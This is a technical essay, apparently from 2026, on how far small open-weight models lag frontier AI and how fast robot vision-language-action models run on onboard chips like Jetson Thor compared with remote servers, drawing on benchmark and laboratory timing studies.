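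The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of 4 months, or 8 points, since January. These two numbers don't fit together very well, because Epoch AI estimates that the frontier gains 14 points a year, and at that rate 8 points should take about 7 months.

Much of the difference comes from a lenient rule for when a model has caught up. Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times on resampled data and counted an open model as level with an older closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. If the rule required the open model to have a higher score outright, the lag would be 6 months. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 says estimates also differ because an analyst can measure the lag from the frontier model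 just above the trailing model, from the one just below it, or by comparing trend lines. The author prefers trend lines, which treat both sides alike but can hide a sudden change.

The choice of benchmark matters more than any of this. Across 17 benchmarks, open-weight models trail by roughly 4 to 6 months on those with public questions and by 8 to 10 months on those with private ones. The obvious explanation is that some developers, deliberately or not, train on material close to the public questions. The testing could also account for part of the private gap, because testers often run open models through outside hosting firms, whose set-ups sometimes degrade the output. People who use the models for paid work view them more favourably than these gaps would suggest. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that the open-weight models GLM 5.3 and Kimi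 K3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue.

A more recent estimate for models that fit on one GPU requires combining index scores from two sources. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculates that the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months, with a score of 51. Tunguz, an investor who blogs about AI, reports that Qwen3.8-27B scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis index two months after GLM-5.2 came out. If both scores use the same version of the index, a model small enough for a gaming card reached GPT-5.4's level about five months after GPT-5.4 came out, a slightly shorter lag behind the frontier than in 2025. By then the frontier had advanced further, with Claude Fable 5 already scoring 60 in June.

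Frontier capability takes longer to reach smaller devices. In *Pocket Power* (2026), Tunguz estimates a delay of 3 to 4 months for a laptop and 23 months for a phone. Thor's memory capacity is much closer to a laptop's than to a phone's.

### What a steady lag would mean

Let $F(t)$ be the frontier's score at time $t$, rising by $g$ points a year, and suppose that models small enough for a robot follow $L$ years behind. Their score is then $R(t) = F(t - L)$, and

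$$R(L) = F(0), \qquad F(L) - R(L) = gL$$

If frontier models improve by 14 points a year and robots lag them by nine months, a robot could match today's frontier model nine months from now. The frontier would by then have moved 10.5 points further on, more than the roughly 8 points that separate GPT-5 from GPT-5.5. The gap would be the same ten years later. Whether a robot can clear tables depends on $R(t)$, but the gap matters to someone who wants the best available judgement in an emergency.

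The formula applies only if someone keeps installing new models. A robot that starts nine months behind and then works offline for two years without an update ends up 38.5 points behind. For comparison, GPT-4 and GPT-5.5, released three years apart, differ by 32 points in Epoch AI's data.

The lag may not be steady. On LMArena, models that run on gaming GPUs were gaining 125 points a year in 2025 while the frontier gained 80, so the lag there was shrinking. For open-weight models of any size, the lag averaged 3 months in the period up to October 2025, then grew to 4 months in early 2026.

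### How much accuracy a watt buys

Saad-Falcon and colleagues, at Stanford University and the company Together AI, tested whether small models could take over work from data centres. They define intelligence per watt as

$$\text{intelligence per watt} = \frac{\text{average accuracy}}{\text{average power in watts}}$$

and measured it for more than 20 models with at most 20 billion active parameters. The models answered about a million questions, half of them real ChatGPT prompts and nearly all the rest reasoning problems, on hardware that ranged from an Apple desktop to data-centre GPUs.

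The best local model of 2023 answered 23.2% of the questions successfully, and the best of 2025 answered 71.3%. Accuracy per watt rose 5.3-fold over the same two years. Better models contributed a factor of 3.1 and better chips a factor of 1.7. Power draw determines how hot a robot's computer gets, but energy per answer matters more for battery life. Accuracy per joule rose 18-fold, mostly because newer chips finish sooner.

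The paper reports that local models can successfully handle 88.7% of the questions. That figure assumes a system that picks the right one of 20-odd models for every question, and it was calculated with the correct answers already known. Matching the best single model, at about 71%, would be a good result for a robot. The standard for success is also weaker than it sounds. For chat prompts, a local model succeeds if an AI judge rates its reply at least as good as one from Qwen3-235B, which is an open-weight model and not the best closed model.

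Results varied a lot with the kind of question. The best local model succeeded on 88.9% of chat prompts but only 64.9% of the main set of reasoning problems. Of the reasoning problems about installation, maintenance and repair, 56% were solved by at least one local model, compared with 41% of those about architecture and engineering. These were written questions, so the results don't measure whether a robot could do the physical work.

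When running the same models, Nvidia's B200 data-centre chip achieved 1.4 times the accuracy per watt and 1.6 to 2.3 times the accuracy per joule of Apple's M4 Max, a laptop chip. SambaNova's SN40L, another data-centre chip, achieved up to 7.4 times the M4 Max's accuracy per joule. All the chips handled one question at a time, which removes the data centre's main advantage. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues had a data-centre chip process 64 questions together, its accuracy per joule rose by a further factor of 11 to 20. So a robot uses many times more energy per answer than a busy data centre does, even when both run the same model.

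Accuracy per watt can mislead a robot designer who uses no other measure. A model that is right half as often but uses a third of the power gets a better score, even though few people would want it controlling a household robot.

### Estimates of algorithmic progress

Better training methods keep reducing the model size needed for a given ability. Estimates of the pace range from a few-fold over two years to nearly thirty-fold in two months, mainly because people measure different things.

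The 3.1-fold gain reported in *Intelligence per Watt* is a ratio of success rates, which cannot exceed 100%, so a perfect model would improve on the latest rate of 71.3% by only a factor of 1.4. A Hugging Face article reports that the best model for a 128 GB laptop rose from an index score of 10 in May 2024 to 47 in May 2026, and calls this a doubling of intelligence every 10.7 months. The rise is real, but "doubling" describes it poorly, because the index stops at 100 and another year at that rate would give a score of 102. The article itself projects a score of about 75 by May 2027.

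Comparing model sizes gives much more dramatic numbers. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4 had an LMArena score of 1,275 in June 2023, and Google's Gemma 2 27B reached 1,286 a year later. Epoch AI lists GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters, which would make Gemma 2 27B 67 times smaller, but OpenAI has never confirmed that size. Qwen3.8-27B came out two months after GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion parameters, and is 28 times smaller.

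Such ratios exaggerate progress, because the first model to reach a score is seldom the smallest that could have done so. *The best Chinese open-weight models* (Understanding AI, 2025) reports that Qwen3 models with 4, 32 and 235 billion parameters score 43, 52 and 57 on an older version of the index. The 32-billion-parameter model is about seven times smaller than the largest but scores 5 points lower, a gap that a modest improvement in training can close.

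Forecasts for small hardware depend on how much one trusts index scores. In a 2026 talk, *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman predicted that a single RTX 5090 would run a model in GLM-5.2's class in roughly 18 months. By index scores, Qwen3.8-27B reached that level within two months. Either the forecast was far too cautious or the two models are less alike than their scores suggest. Public benchmarks have long overstated the abilities of small models, which favours the second explanation.

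Progress can also look sudden to users. Couch (2026), in *LLMs running on my laptop can drive coding agents now*, found that three models small enough for his laptop all scored 0% on a test of multi-step coding. Two such models released within the next four months scored 90%. One mistake can make a long task fail, so a moderate drop in the error rate at each step can take a model from almost always failing to usually succeeding. If the same is true of robot tasks, small planners may seem useless until shortly before they become good enough.

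### From a gaming card to a robot

Thor has four times the memory of an RTX 5090 but less than a sixth of its bandwidth (273 GB a second, against about 1,790). The card can also draw 575 watts, more than four times Thor's maximum. A dense model at Epoch AI's 40-billion-parameter limit could generate up to about 90 tokens a second on the card, against 14 on Thor. The 6-to-12-month lag therefore applies to a robot only if its task allows for the slower generation.

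Mixture-of-experts models recover most of the lost speed for a small loss of quality. Qwen3.6 35B A3B, which has 3 billion active parameters, scores 43 on the index, 3 points below the dense Qwen3.6 27B. On Thor its ceiling is about 170 tokens a second, compared with 18 for the dense model. Speed matters because small models often reason at length. Tunguz watched a local 35-billion-parameter model generate 993 tokens to produce a six-word answer about how to handle a message. Thor would need at least 6 seconds to generate that many tokens with the mixture-of-experts model and at least 55 with the dense one.

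Epoch AI warns that small models can also be worse in use than their benchmark scores suggest. *We installed Alibaba's 9-billion-parameter qwen3.5-9b AI on a USB hard drive* (Buntz, 2026) lists six benchmarks, and Qwen3.5-9B beat gpt-oss-120B, a model about twelve times its size, on all of them. But when Buntz asked Qwen3.5-9B who had made it, it answered Google instead of Alibaba. Qwen3.5-9B would also be no faster than gpt-oss-120B on Thor, because it uses all its 9.65 billion parameters for every token, while gpt-oss-120B uses 5.1 billion.

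Lasn (2026), in *What a Local LLM Can Do in 2026*, tested Google's Gemma 4 models with 138 checks he wrote himself instead of published benchmarks. Routine jobs such as calling a software tool or writing a short function almost always worked. The smallest model had more trouble with arithmetic and logic, passing 7 of 12 checks, and with agent loops, passing 3 of 6. In an agent loop, a model acts, reads the result and acts again, as a robot's planning layer does for hours at a time. Letting the smallest model reason first raised its scores to 9 of 12 and 5 of 6.

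Facts are especially hard to compress. A model can use one method of addition for every sum, but knowing the boiling point of acetone doesn't help it recall a library's opening hours, so each fact takes up its own space. In *Local agentic workflows are getting crazy good*, Sagrista finds that Qwen3.6 27B and 35B A3B know less across many fields than models with nearly a trillion parameters, but come very close to them with the right tools.

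An offline robot can have some of those tools. Its drive can hold the text of the English Wikipedia, which takes a few tens of gigabytes, along with repair manuals and a map of the building. A search program finds the relevant passage and adds it to the model's input. Small models seem able to use what they are given, since all the Gemma models in Lasn's test answered at least 4 of 5 questions about a long file. Documents go out of date, and they help less when the model doesn't detect that it needs to look something up, or when the missing knowledge is hard to put into words, such as the sound of a cracked bearing.

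None of these benchmarks measures movement. The closest is Epoch AI's furniture test, in which models answer questions about 60 photographs of three IKEA builds. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, with open-weight models about seven months behind. Recognizing from a photo that a shelf is upside down is one of the skills a robot needs to assemble it, but a model that can do this may still be unable to control a robot to turn the shelf over.

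### The next robot computers

Nvidia has doubled the memory of its top robot computer twice, while bandwidth has grown more slowly.

| Computer | First released | Largest memory | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson AGX Xavier | 2018 | 32 GB | 137 GB/s |
| Jetson AGX Orin | 2022 | 64 GB | 205 GB/s |
| Jetson Thor | 2025 | 128 GB | 273 GB/s |

Jetson memory has quadrupled in about seven years while bandwidth has only doubled, so each generation suits mixture-of-experts models better than the last. At this pace, fitting Mistral Large 4 at 4 bits on a Jetson would take three more doublings of memory, until around 2035. A small model with the same abilities will almost certainly come sooner.

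Other local hardware has improved less steadily. Saad-Falcon and colleagues calculate that the memory of local AI hardware grew about 126-fold between 2012 and 2025, with a jump when Apple let the processor and the graphics chip share one large memory. Growth has since stalled in laptops. Hugging Face notes that the most expensive MacBook Pro stayed at 128 GB through three generations of chips, from late 2023 to 2026, so nearly all of the improvement in the AI it could run came from better models.

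A shortage of memory chips makes the next doubling harder. Since late 2025, manufacturers have shifted production towards the more profitable high-bandwidth memory used in data-centre chips, leaving less capacity for the low-power memory that Jetson computers use. Robot makers must compete with phone and laptop makers for that memory, so a model that needs 15 GB instead of 80 now saves them money as well as space. Developers keep releasing small models. PYMNTS's *Small AI Models Give Banks a Way to Keep Sensitive Data In-House* reports that in one week in late 2026, three companies each released a model small enough for a laptop or a single chip.

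## Laboratory timings of robot models on onboard computers

Models that control a robot's movements are much smaller than the language models discussed so far. Most of the openly available ones have between half a billion and eight billion parameters, so any of them fits easily in Jetson Thor's 128 GB of memory. Their speeds vary far more than their sizes. In a single call, a model takes in camera images and returns one or more movements. Published timings for one call on Thor range from 44 milliseconds to about 20 seconds.

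### A model that takes 20 seconds to respond

The slowest timings come from Vishwanathan and colleagues, who ran MolmoAct-7B, a VLA with 7 billion parameters, on Thor and Orin in March 2026. Each update took roughly 20 to 30 seconds, which is 200 to 300 times the 100 milliseconds allowed by their minimum of 10 updates a second. About 75% of that time was spent on generation, in which the model generates its reasoning about the scene one token at a time. As a result, Thor was only 1.4 times as fast as Orin despite its greater computing power.

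The bandwidth formula accounts for these numbers fairly well. At 16 bits per weight, the model takes up 14 GB. Thor needs 51 milliseconds to read that much data, so it can generate about 290 tokens in 15 seconds. A model that writes a long paragraph before each movement will be slow on any computer with Thor's memory bandwidth.

In the team's simulations of faster memory, the larger models, with up to 100 billion parameters, fell short of 10 updates a second both with graphics-card memory at 1,000 GB per second and with memory that does some of the calculating itself. The simulator is an in-house tool, so outsiders cannot easily check the result. Its stated accuracy of 70 to 90% comes from running language models on existing production chips, and nobody can yet test its predictions for robot computers that haven't been built.

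Even so, a model of this design would be too slow even if the simulator were far off. At 16 bits, 100 billion parameters take up 200 GB. The fastest simulated memory, at 2,180 GB per second, would need 92 milliseconds to deliver them once and 27 seconds to deliver them 290 times. The projection is weakest in its assumption about design, because a large robot model might not generate hundreds of tokens before it moves.

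### Eighteen models on the same task

*VLA-HWBench* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) timed 18 open models on Thor and on the Ryzen AI Max+ PRO 395, an AMD laptop chip with nearly the same memory bandwidth. Every model received the same camera images and instruction from LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. One model can produce movements in two ways and was timed both ways, so there are 19 results.

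Model calls on Thor took between 77 milliseconds and 6.3 seconds. Parameter count explained only 9% of the variation in call time on Thor and 15% on the AMD chip. The table shows some of the Thor results without optional speed-ups.

| Model | Parameters | How it produces movements | Time per call | Movements per call | Time per movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 0.9 billion | Refines a whole chunk in several passes | 77 ms | 30 | 2.6 ms |
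| GR00T N1.7 | 3.1 billion | Refines a whole chunk in several passes | 119 ms | 16 | 7.4 ms |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 7.7 billion | Outputs a whole chunk in one pass | 250 ms | 8 | 31 ms |
| π0.5 | 4.1 billion | Refines a whole chunk in several passes | 405 ms | 50 | 8.1 ms |
| MolmoAct2 | 5.4 billion | Refines a whole chunk in several passes | 553 ms | 10 | 55 ms |
| MolmoAct2 | 5.4 billion | Token by token | 1,275 ms | 10 | 128 ms |
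| DeepThinkVLA | 2.9 billion | Reasons, then moves | 2,396 ms | 10 | 240 ms |
| MolmoAct2-Think | 5.5 billion | Reasons, then moves | 4,457 ms | 10 | 446 ms |
| VLA-0 | 3.8 billion | Token by token | 6,293 ms | 8 | 787 ms |

LIBERO's simulated arm moves every 50 milliseconds, so a model keeps up if it takes less than 50 milliseconds per movement. Ten of the 19 configurations were this fast on Thor, and nine were on the AMD chip.

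This test is more lenient than the one Vishwanathan and colleagues used. π0.5 runs at only 2.5 calls a second, a quarter of their minimum, but it supplies movements six times as fast as the arm uses them. The arm therefore moves smoothly, but if it carries out all 50 movements before the next call, the last ones are based on an image almost three seconds old. That delay is probably acceptable for a robot that folds towels, but one that works beside a toddler needs frequent updates as well as a steady supply of movements.

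### Why the number of passes matters more than size

The time a model takes to generate its movements is roughly

$$T_{\text{action}} \approx N \times t$$

where $N$ is the number of passes through the network, one after another, and $t$ is the time for each pass. Many newer models attach a small network, often called an action expert, to a larger one that handles images and language. The action expert starts with random numbers and refines them into a whole chunk of movements, usually in 4 to 10 passes. In the measurements by Xu and colleagues, each pass took between 4 and 107 milliseconds on Thor.

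A model that generates its output token by token must run its full language model for every token, which takes 20 to 52 milliseconds each time. VLA-0 writes its movements as decimal numbers, which requires 208 tokens per call and takes up 99% of the call's running time. GR00T N1.7, which is almost as large, ran 53 times faster.

Comparisons within a single model are better evidence because they rule out differences between models. With the same weights, MolmoAct2 took 2.3 times as long to produce movements token by token as to refine a whole chunk of them. DeepThinkVLA's time fell from 2,396 milliseconds to 142 when Xu and colleagues made it skip its reasoning, but they did not test whether it still completed its tasks.

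Jiang and colleagues used VLA-Perf, the performance calculator they published in February 2026, to calculate how long π0, the predecessor of π0.5, would take to generate movements token by token or by refining a whole chunk at once. A chunk of 50 movements for two arms with 14 joints in total requires 700 numbers. On a B100 data-centre chip, the token-by-token version would take 328 milliseconds, compared with 3.2 milliseconds for the version that refines the whole chunk. Increasing the chunk from 50 movements to 250 lengthened the call by only 11%, while increasing the number of refining passes from 10 to 50 more than doubled its duration.

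A small model can be slower than a large one. *Characterizing Vision-Language-Action Models across XPUs* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared robot models on chips from Nvidia, Intel and Huawei. On an RTX 4090 gaming card, Diffusion Policy, which has fewer than a billion parameters, took 378 milliseconds, while the larger π0 took 102 milliseconds. Diffusion Policy was slower because it refines its movements in 100 passes.

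Among models with the same design, larger ones run more slowly. Jiang and colleagues calculated how fast larger versions of π0 would run on Thor. The original, with 2.7 billion parameters, could run at 19 calls a second, a 9-billion-parameter version at 3.9, and a 17-billion-parameter version at 2.1. An 81-billion-parameter version would not fit in Thor's memory at 16 bits. It would fit at 4 bits, and because each call would then read about as many bytes as the 17-billion version does at 16 bits, it might run at around two calls a second. That is too slow for catching a falling cup but fast enough for a planning layer. These are best-case figures, and nobody has trained the larger versions, but they suggest that a large robot model need not take 20 seconds per call.

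Onboard reasoning may also be practical if the robot does it less often. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On-Device Robotic Planning*, ran planners with 3 to 4 billion parameters on a Jetson Orin NX with 16 GB of memory. Their software checks whether the scene has changed in a way that matters, and the planner reasons again only when a quick check cannot confirm the current plan. On average, the robot worked 15 times faster than when it reasoned at regular intervals, and accuracy fell by 3.7%. The speedup depends on how often the plan has to change, so it would presumably be smaller in a busy kitchen than in an empty corridor.

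### Memory or arithmetic

Vishwanathan and colleagues conclude that memory limits the speed of robot models. Zhou and colleagues conclude that memory limits only the action expert, while computing power limits the part that handles images and language. These conclusions mostly agree once the chip is specified.

A processor can use each weight it reads for every token it handles in the same pass. A 16-bit weight takes two bytes to read and requires about two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition. With $n$ tokens in the pass,

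$$\text{operations per byte} \approx \frac{2n}{2} = n$$

A chip's balance point is its peak number of operations per second divided by its memory bandwidth. If a stage of the model performs fewer operations per byte than the balance point, memory bandwidth limits its speed and the stage is memory-bound. Above the balance point, the stage is compute-bound because the limit is how fast the processor can perform operations.

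Jiang and colleagues applied this test to the three stages of π0, counting the weights and any other data the processor has to read.

| Chip | Balance point (operations per byte) | Vision stage (321) | Language stage (543) | Action stage (54) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Thor | 1,481 | Memory-bound | Memory-bound | Memory-bound |
| RTX 4090 | 164 | Compute-bound | Compute-bound | Memory-bound |
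| A100 | 153 | Compute-bound | Compute-bound | Memory-bound |
| H100 | 295 | Compute-bound | Compute-bound | Memory-bound |
| B100 | 219 | Compute-bound | Compute-bound | Memory-bound |

Every row uses the same model. Its vision and language stages each process about 800 tokens at once, enough to keep a data-centre chip or gaming card busy. That is too few for Thor because its computing power is so high relative to its memory bandwidth. The action stage processes only about 50 tokens at once and is memory-bound on every device, as is text generation, which processes one token per pass.

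Thor's balance point is uncertain because the studies assume different peak speeds. Jiang and colleagues use 400 trillion operations a second, Vishwanathan and colleagues use 500 trillion, and Xu and colleagues list 258 trillion. Even at the lowest speed, the balance point is 945 operations per byte, so all three stages are still memory-bound. Zhou and colleagues also give 945 for Thor and calculate about 840 operations per byte for π0's language stage. By their numbers, that stage is narrowly memory-bound on Thor but compute-bound on an RTX 4090 or an Orin.

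In *Beyond LLM Serving*, Jung, Moon and colleagues (2027) slowed down parts of the computer to test whether arithmetic or memory limited the speed of their four robot models. When they cut the speed of Thor's graphics processor by a factor of 3.6, the models' stages took only 1.3 to 2.3 times as long. A stage limited purely by arithmetic would have taken 3.6 times as long, so no stage depended on arithmetic alone. Cutting the memory speed by a factor of 6.4 made the stages take 3.3 to 4.7 times as long, but the two results aren't directly comparable because memory was slowed more than the processor. On Orin, which has less computing power relative to its memory bandwidth, slowing the processor affected the image and language stages more than slowing the memory did.

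A successor to Thor would therefore benefit more from extra bandwidth than from extra computing power, at least for models like these. Giving a model memory of past events makes the bandwidth shortage worse. Jiang and colleagues calculate that letting π0 use its last 100 views would lengthen a call on Thor from 53 milliseconds to 123, and that using 1,000 views would lengthen it to 768.

### How much time the software wastes

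These limits describe what the hardware could do with perfect software. For π0 on Thor, Jiang and colleagues calculated 53 milliseconds, while Zhou and colleagues measured 246 milliseconds. The table gives Zhou and colleagues' measurements for the same model on five chips, using standard software.

| Chip | Time per call for π0 | Price of the hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia RTX 4090 | 102 ms | $3,500 |
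| Nvidia Jetson Thor | 246 ms | $3,400 |
| Intel Arc B60 Pro | 307 ms | $599 |
| Huawei Ascend 310P | 818 ms | $1,030 |
| Nvidia Jetson Orin | 921 ms | $1,999 |

Thor used the least energy of the five, about half as much as the RTX 4090. Compiling the model, which merges many small operations into fewer large ones, cut its run time on Thor to 163 milliseconds.

Xu and colleagues used better software to make π0.5 run 7.2 times as fast on Thor. They started with a version that returns 10 movements instead of 50, which took 318 milliseconds. Compiling it reduced the time to 128 milliseconds, a runtime written specially for robot models reduced it to 73, and using 4-bit weights for part of the network reduced it to 44. GR00T N1.7 went from 119 milliseconds to 46.

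These measurements also show roughly how optimistic the calculated figures are. At 16 bits, the special runtime took 73 milliseconds with two camera images, and each extra image added about 13 milliseconds. With the three images that Jiang and colleagues assumed, it would take about 86 milliseconds, or 1.6 times their figure for the closely related π0. They also checked their method against real timings of π0 on an RTX 4090, where the best software took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as they predicted.

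After these speed-ups, the refining passes run close to the memory limit, and other work takes a larger share of the time. In the fastest version of GR00T N1.7, preparing the images and instruction on the ordinary processor took 39% of the call. About a third of that preparation time went to waking idle processor cores, a delay an engineer can fix without buying anything. But the fastest runtime supports 4-bit weights for only two of the 18 models, and only on Nvidia's computer, so most robot builders can't yet get such speeds by downloading a model and switching on an option.

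### From faster calls to completed tasks

Timing a model on a fixed set of images doesn't show whether a robot using it can pick up a cup. Jiang and colleagues assume that every model they analyse is accurate enough. Xu and colleagues compared movements before and after each speed-up and found that compiling π0.5 could reverse a command to the gripper, but they didn't measure how often tasks then failed. They also limited each series of timed calls to about 90 seconds, which is too short to show whether a computer slows down as it heats up inside a robot's torso.

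Speeding up a model can make a robot worse at its job. Zhou and colleagues stored the weights of OpenVLA, an older token-by-token model, at 4 bits and tested it on LIBERO. It ran 14% faster, but its average success rate fell from 76.5% to 67.7%, and from 88% to 64% on tasks that involve recognising different objects. Language models lose much less on written tests at 4 bits, so a robot builder can't rely on those tests to choose a compression method. Newer methods may do less damage. Xu and colleagues tried π0.5 with partly 4-bit weights on 11 images, and it usually produced nearly the same movements as before, although one image gave a noticeably different result.

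Jung and colleagues studied the link between response speed and success in 43,200 simulated attempts at 40 LIBERO tasks. Each movement changed the images the model received next, and response times came from a real RTX 4090, Thor or Orin. The study tested GR00T N1.6, π0.5, OpenVLA-OFT and Cosmos-Policy, a world action model. The slowest responses on Thor averaged 127 milliseconds for GR00T and just over a second for Cosmos-Policy.

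The simulated arm requested its next chunk when 10%, 25% or 50% of the current one remained. To avoid running out of movements, the interval between movements must satisfy

$$\Delta t \ge \frac{T}{\lceil K p \rceil}$$

where $T$ is the response time, $K$ is the number of movements in a chunk, $p$ is the share remaining when the arm makes the request, and the brackets mean rounding up. An earlier request lets the arm move faster. For π0.5 on Thor, with 10 movements per chunk and a safety margin, the interval fell from 271 milliseconds at 10% to 54 at 50%.

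Success fell in every case as the arm sped up, by as much as 56 percentage points. At 50%, the arm makes five movements between taking a picture and starting the chunk based on it, so the new movements are planned for a position the arm has already left. At 10%, it makes only one. π0.5 lost the least accuracy of the four models. On Thor at the slowest setting, it completed 95.7% of the long tasks while making fewer than four movements a second.

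A robot with a slow onboard computer can thus achieve a high success rate if it moves slowly and the objects stay where they are. The simulation by Jung and colleagues did not account for physical disturbances, camera delays, or differences between simulated and real contact. The tasks also did not test whether a 271-millisecond interval is short enough for the robot to react to a person reaching across the table.

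## Experiments comparing onboard with remote computing

Jung and colleagues used a simulated arm with no radio link. *Offload or Overload*, a study from March 2026, tested real robots with the same software running on computers that ranged from a small board on the robot to a cloud server.

The team used three types of robot. Two SO-101 arms, which cost about $300 each, stood at a table with cameras on both arms and another above. A TurtleBot 4, a $2,000 wheeled base without an arm, did the mapping and navigation. A Stretch 3, a $25,000 wheeled robot with a gripper, explored a laboratory.

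The arms ran π0.5 and had 70 seconds to pass a roll of tape from one to the other and put it in a box. The TurtleBot built a map labelled with the objects it detected, and in a separate test drove around a corner towards an obstacle missing from its map. The Stretch had to check whether the laboratory door was open. The team repeated each task 20 times.

The onboard computers were Thor and two older Jetsons, an AGX Orin with 32 GB of memory and an Orin Nano with 8 GB. The nearby computers were a DGX Spark, which is a desktop machine with 128 GB of memory, and a server with an Nvidia L4 GPU. The cloud computer had an A100, a data-centre GPU from 2020. The robots reached the remote machines over Wi-Fi or a private 5G network, and the round trip to the A100 took less than 15 milliseconds, which is fast for a cloud connection.

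| Test | Remote A100 | Thor | AGX Orin, 32 GB | Orin Nano, 8 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tape handover, success | 80% | 80% | 30% | Too little memory |
| Time to compute a chunk | 60 ms | 144 ms | 440 ms | Too little memory |
| Length of a successful handover | 34 s | 34 s | 42 s | Too little memory |
| Checking the laboratory door | 312 s | 360 s | 511 s | Too little memory |
| Mapping from 30 s of video | Reference | 59% longer | 383% longer | Too little memory |
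| Avoiding the hidden obstacle | 100% | 100% | 100% | 70% |

### Why the handover failed on Orin

π0.5 produces chunks of 50 movements, and the arms carried out 20 of them before switching to a new chunk. The team also used a method that smooths the change from one chunk to the next, but still expected to need each chunk within 100 to 200 milliseconds. Thor met that limit. Orin took more than twice as long, so the arms ran out of movements, stopped, and started again with a jerk. Most failures came while picking up the tape or passing it across, when an error of a few centimetres is enough to drop it.

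Orin's movements were also out of date by the time it had computed them. If the arms make 30 movements a second, the rate at which their cameras record, they make about 13 while Orin computes a chunk, compared with 4 for Thor and 2 for the A100. Slowing the arms might have helped some of Orin's attempts succeed, as the simulations by Jung and colleagues suggest, but a handover took 42 of the 70 seconds allowed, which limited how far the arms could slow down.

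With 20 attempts, 80% means 16 successes and 30% means 6. If the computers were equally good, a gap that large would appear by chance about 4 times in 1,000, so Orin is almost certainly worse. It is much less certain that Thor and the A100 are equally good. Sixteen successes out of 20 are compatible with a true success rate from about 58% to 92%, so one could be noticeably better without the test showing it.

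### Memory and battery life

Without DreamZero, the full set of models and the operating system need about 50 GB of memory. Thor can hold all of this, but the 32 GB Orin cannot, and loading each model from disk as needed would take many seconds. Nvidia's 64 GB AGX Orin could also hold everything, but the extra memory alone would not shorten the 440-millisecond chunks.

The team measured the computers' power draw with a smart plug and used it to estimate battery life for the Stretch 3. The robot's battery stores 216 watt-hours (Wh), and its motors and sensors use 30 watts on average. With an onboard computer that draws $P$ watts, the battery lasts

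$$\text{hours} = \frac{216}{30 + P}$$

If all the models run remotely, the robot needs only a Raspberry Pi 5, a small 6-watt computer, to relay data. The battery then lasts 6 hours, compared with 2.4 hours with a 60-watt computer onboard. The team's largest estimate, a 160% longer battery life, implies an onboard computer that draws about 64 watts.

Six watts may be too low an estimate for the relay. Chiam and colleagues allow 20 to 30 watts for the radio and the computer that prepares the camera images, and at that power the Stretch 3 would run for 3.6 to 4.3 hours. The saving also depends on the robot. A humanoid with a 2 kWh battery and a body that uses 300 watts would run for 6.5 hours with the 6-watt relay and 5.6 hours with the 60-watt computer. A 60-watt computer alone would drain the TurtleBot's 26 Wh battery in 26 minutes.

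### How much delay the network can add

For a single robot, remote computing gives a faster response only if

$$T_{\text{remote}} + \text{round trip} < T_{\text{onboard}}$$

For the handover, the A100 took 60 milliseconds and Thor took 144, so the A100 responds sooner as long as the round trip takes less than 84 milliseconds. Against Orin, the round trip can take up to 380 milliseconds. These margins depend on the software as well as the chips. Xu and colleagues got a version of π0.5 that returns 10 movements down to 44 milliseconds on Thor, less than the A100's 60 milliseconds even with no network delay. Better software would speed up the A100 too, but it wouldn't shorten the network delay.

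To test the effect of delay, the team ran the handover on the DGX Spark and added an average of 10 milliseconds in each direction, with a standard deviation of 15. Success fell from 80% to 70%, a difference of two attempts. Two equally good systems would differ by at least that much about seven times in ten, so the result on its own is weak evidence that late chunks cause failures. Switching to the faster A100 brought success back to 80%. Under similar delays, the TurtleBot's success at avoiding the obstacle fell from 100% to 80%, a difference of only four attempts.

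Other robots on the same network can cause longer delays. The team recorded the data the Stretch 3 sent, about 50 megabits per second, and replayed it from several Wi-Fi devices at once. The average round trip for an otherwise idle device rose to nearly 25 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of up to 50 milliseconds. With that much variation, a round trip of 84 milliseconds is little more than one standard deviation above the average, so Thor would often have responded sooner.

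Distance adds more delay. Nokia, Nvidia and T-Mobile ran a trial at a stadium near Los Angeles, where wheeled robots from Serve Robotics greeted visitors and ran sports quizzes. According to ETN's *Nokian tekoälyverkko tekee roboteista nopeampia*, the robots took 502 milliseconds to respond to what they saw when using the cloud and 276 when using computing inside the mobile network, with the same model and a similar GPU. A lighter model took 158. The cloud's extra 226 milliseconds would be acceptable in a quiz, but that is far more than the 84 milliseconds the A100 has to spare in the handover. Nokia hopes to help mobile operators sell this kind of computing, and the trial measured response times but not success at a physical task.

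Sending work to a nearby server can also slow it down. Head Topics' *エッジAIとロボット推論* describes a 2026 study called vAccSOL, in which moving a robot's vision models to a server usually let it process more images. But with some models that outline every object in a picture, the robot processed fewer frames per second because sending the images took more time than the server saved.

### What video compression costs

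A robot that relies on remote computing has to send camera images continuously. The three cameras used for the handover produced about 100 megabits per second without loss of quality, so a few dozen robots could fill a wireless network. Standard video compression reduced this to 12 or 6.5 megabits per second, but the arms then succeeded less often. The team reports that compression can lower accuracy by nearly 20% in the handover and mapping tests, and the heaviest compression in the mapping test lowered it by more.

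The mapping test shows which ways of sending less data harm the map least. At full quality, the TurtleBot sent 20.3 megabits per second and its map contained 59 different objects. The table gives the share of those objects that the robot still found when it sent less data.

| Resolution | Images per second | Megabits per second | Objects still found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 640 × 480 | 10 | 13.7 | 91.5% |
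| 320 × 240 | 15 | 5.4 | 84.7% |
| 640 × 480 | 1 | 1.8 | 71.2% |
| 160 × 120 | 15 | 1.7 | 81.4% |

The settings in the last two rows use almost the same amount of data, but the robot found more objects with many small pictures than with a few sharp ones. A moving robot sees each object only briefly, so it probably misses some entirely at one picture a second. The results are compared with the robot's own best map rather than a list of what was in the room, so if that map included an object that wasn't there, and the robot later left it out, that would count as a miss.

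### Microsoft's stake in the result

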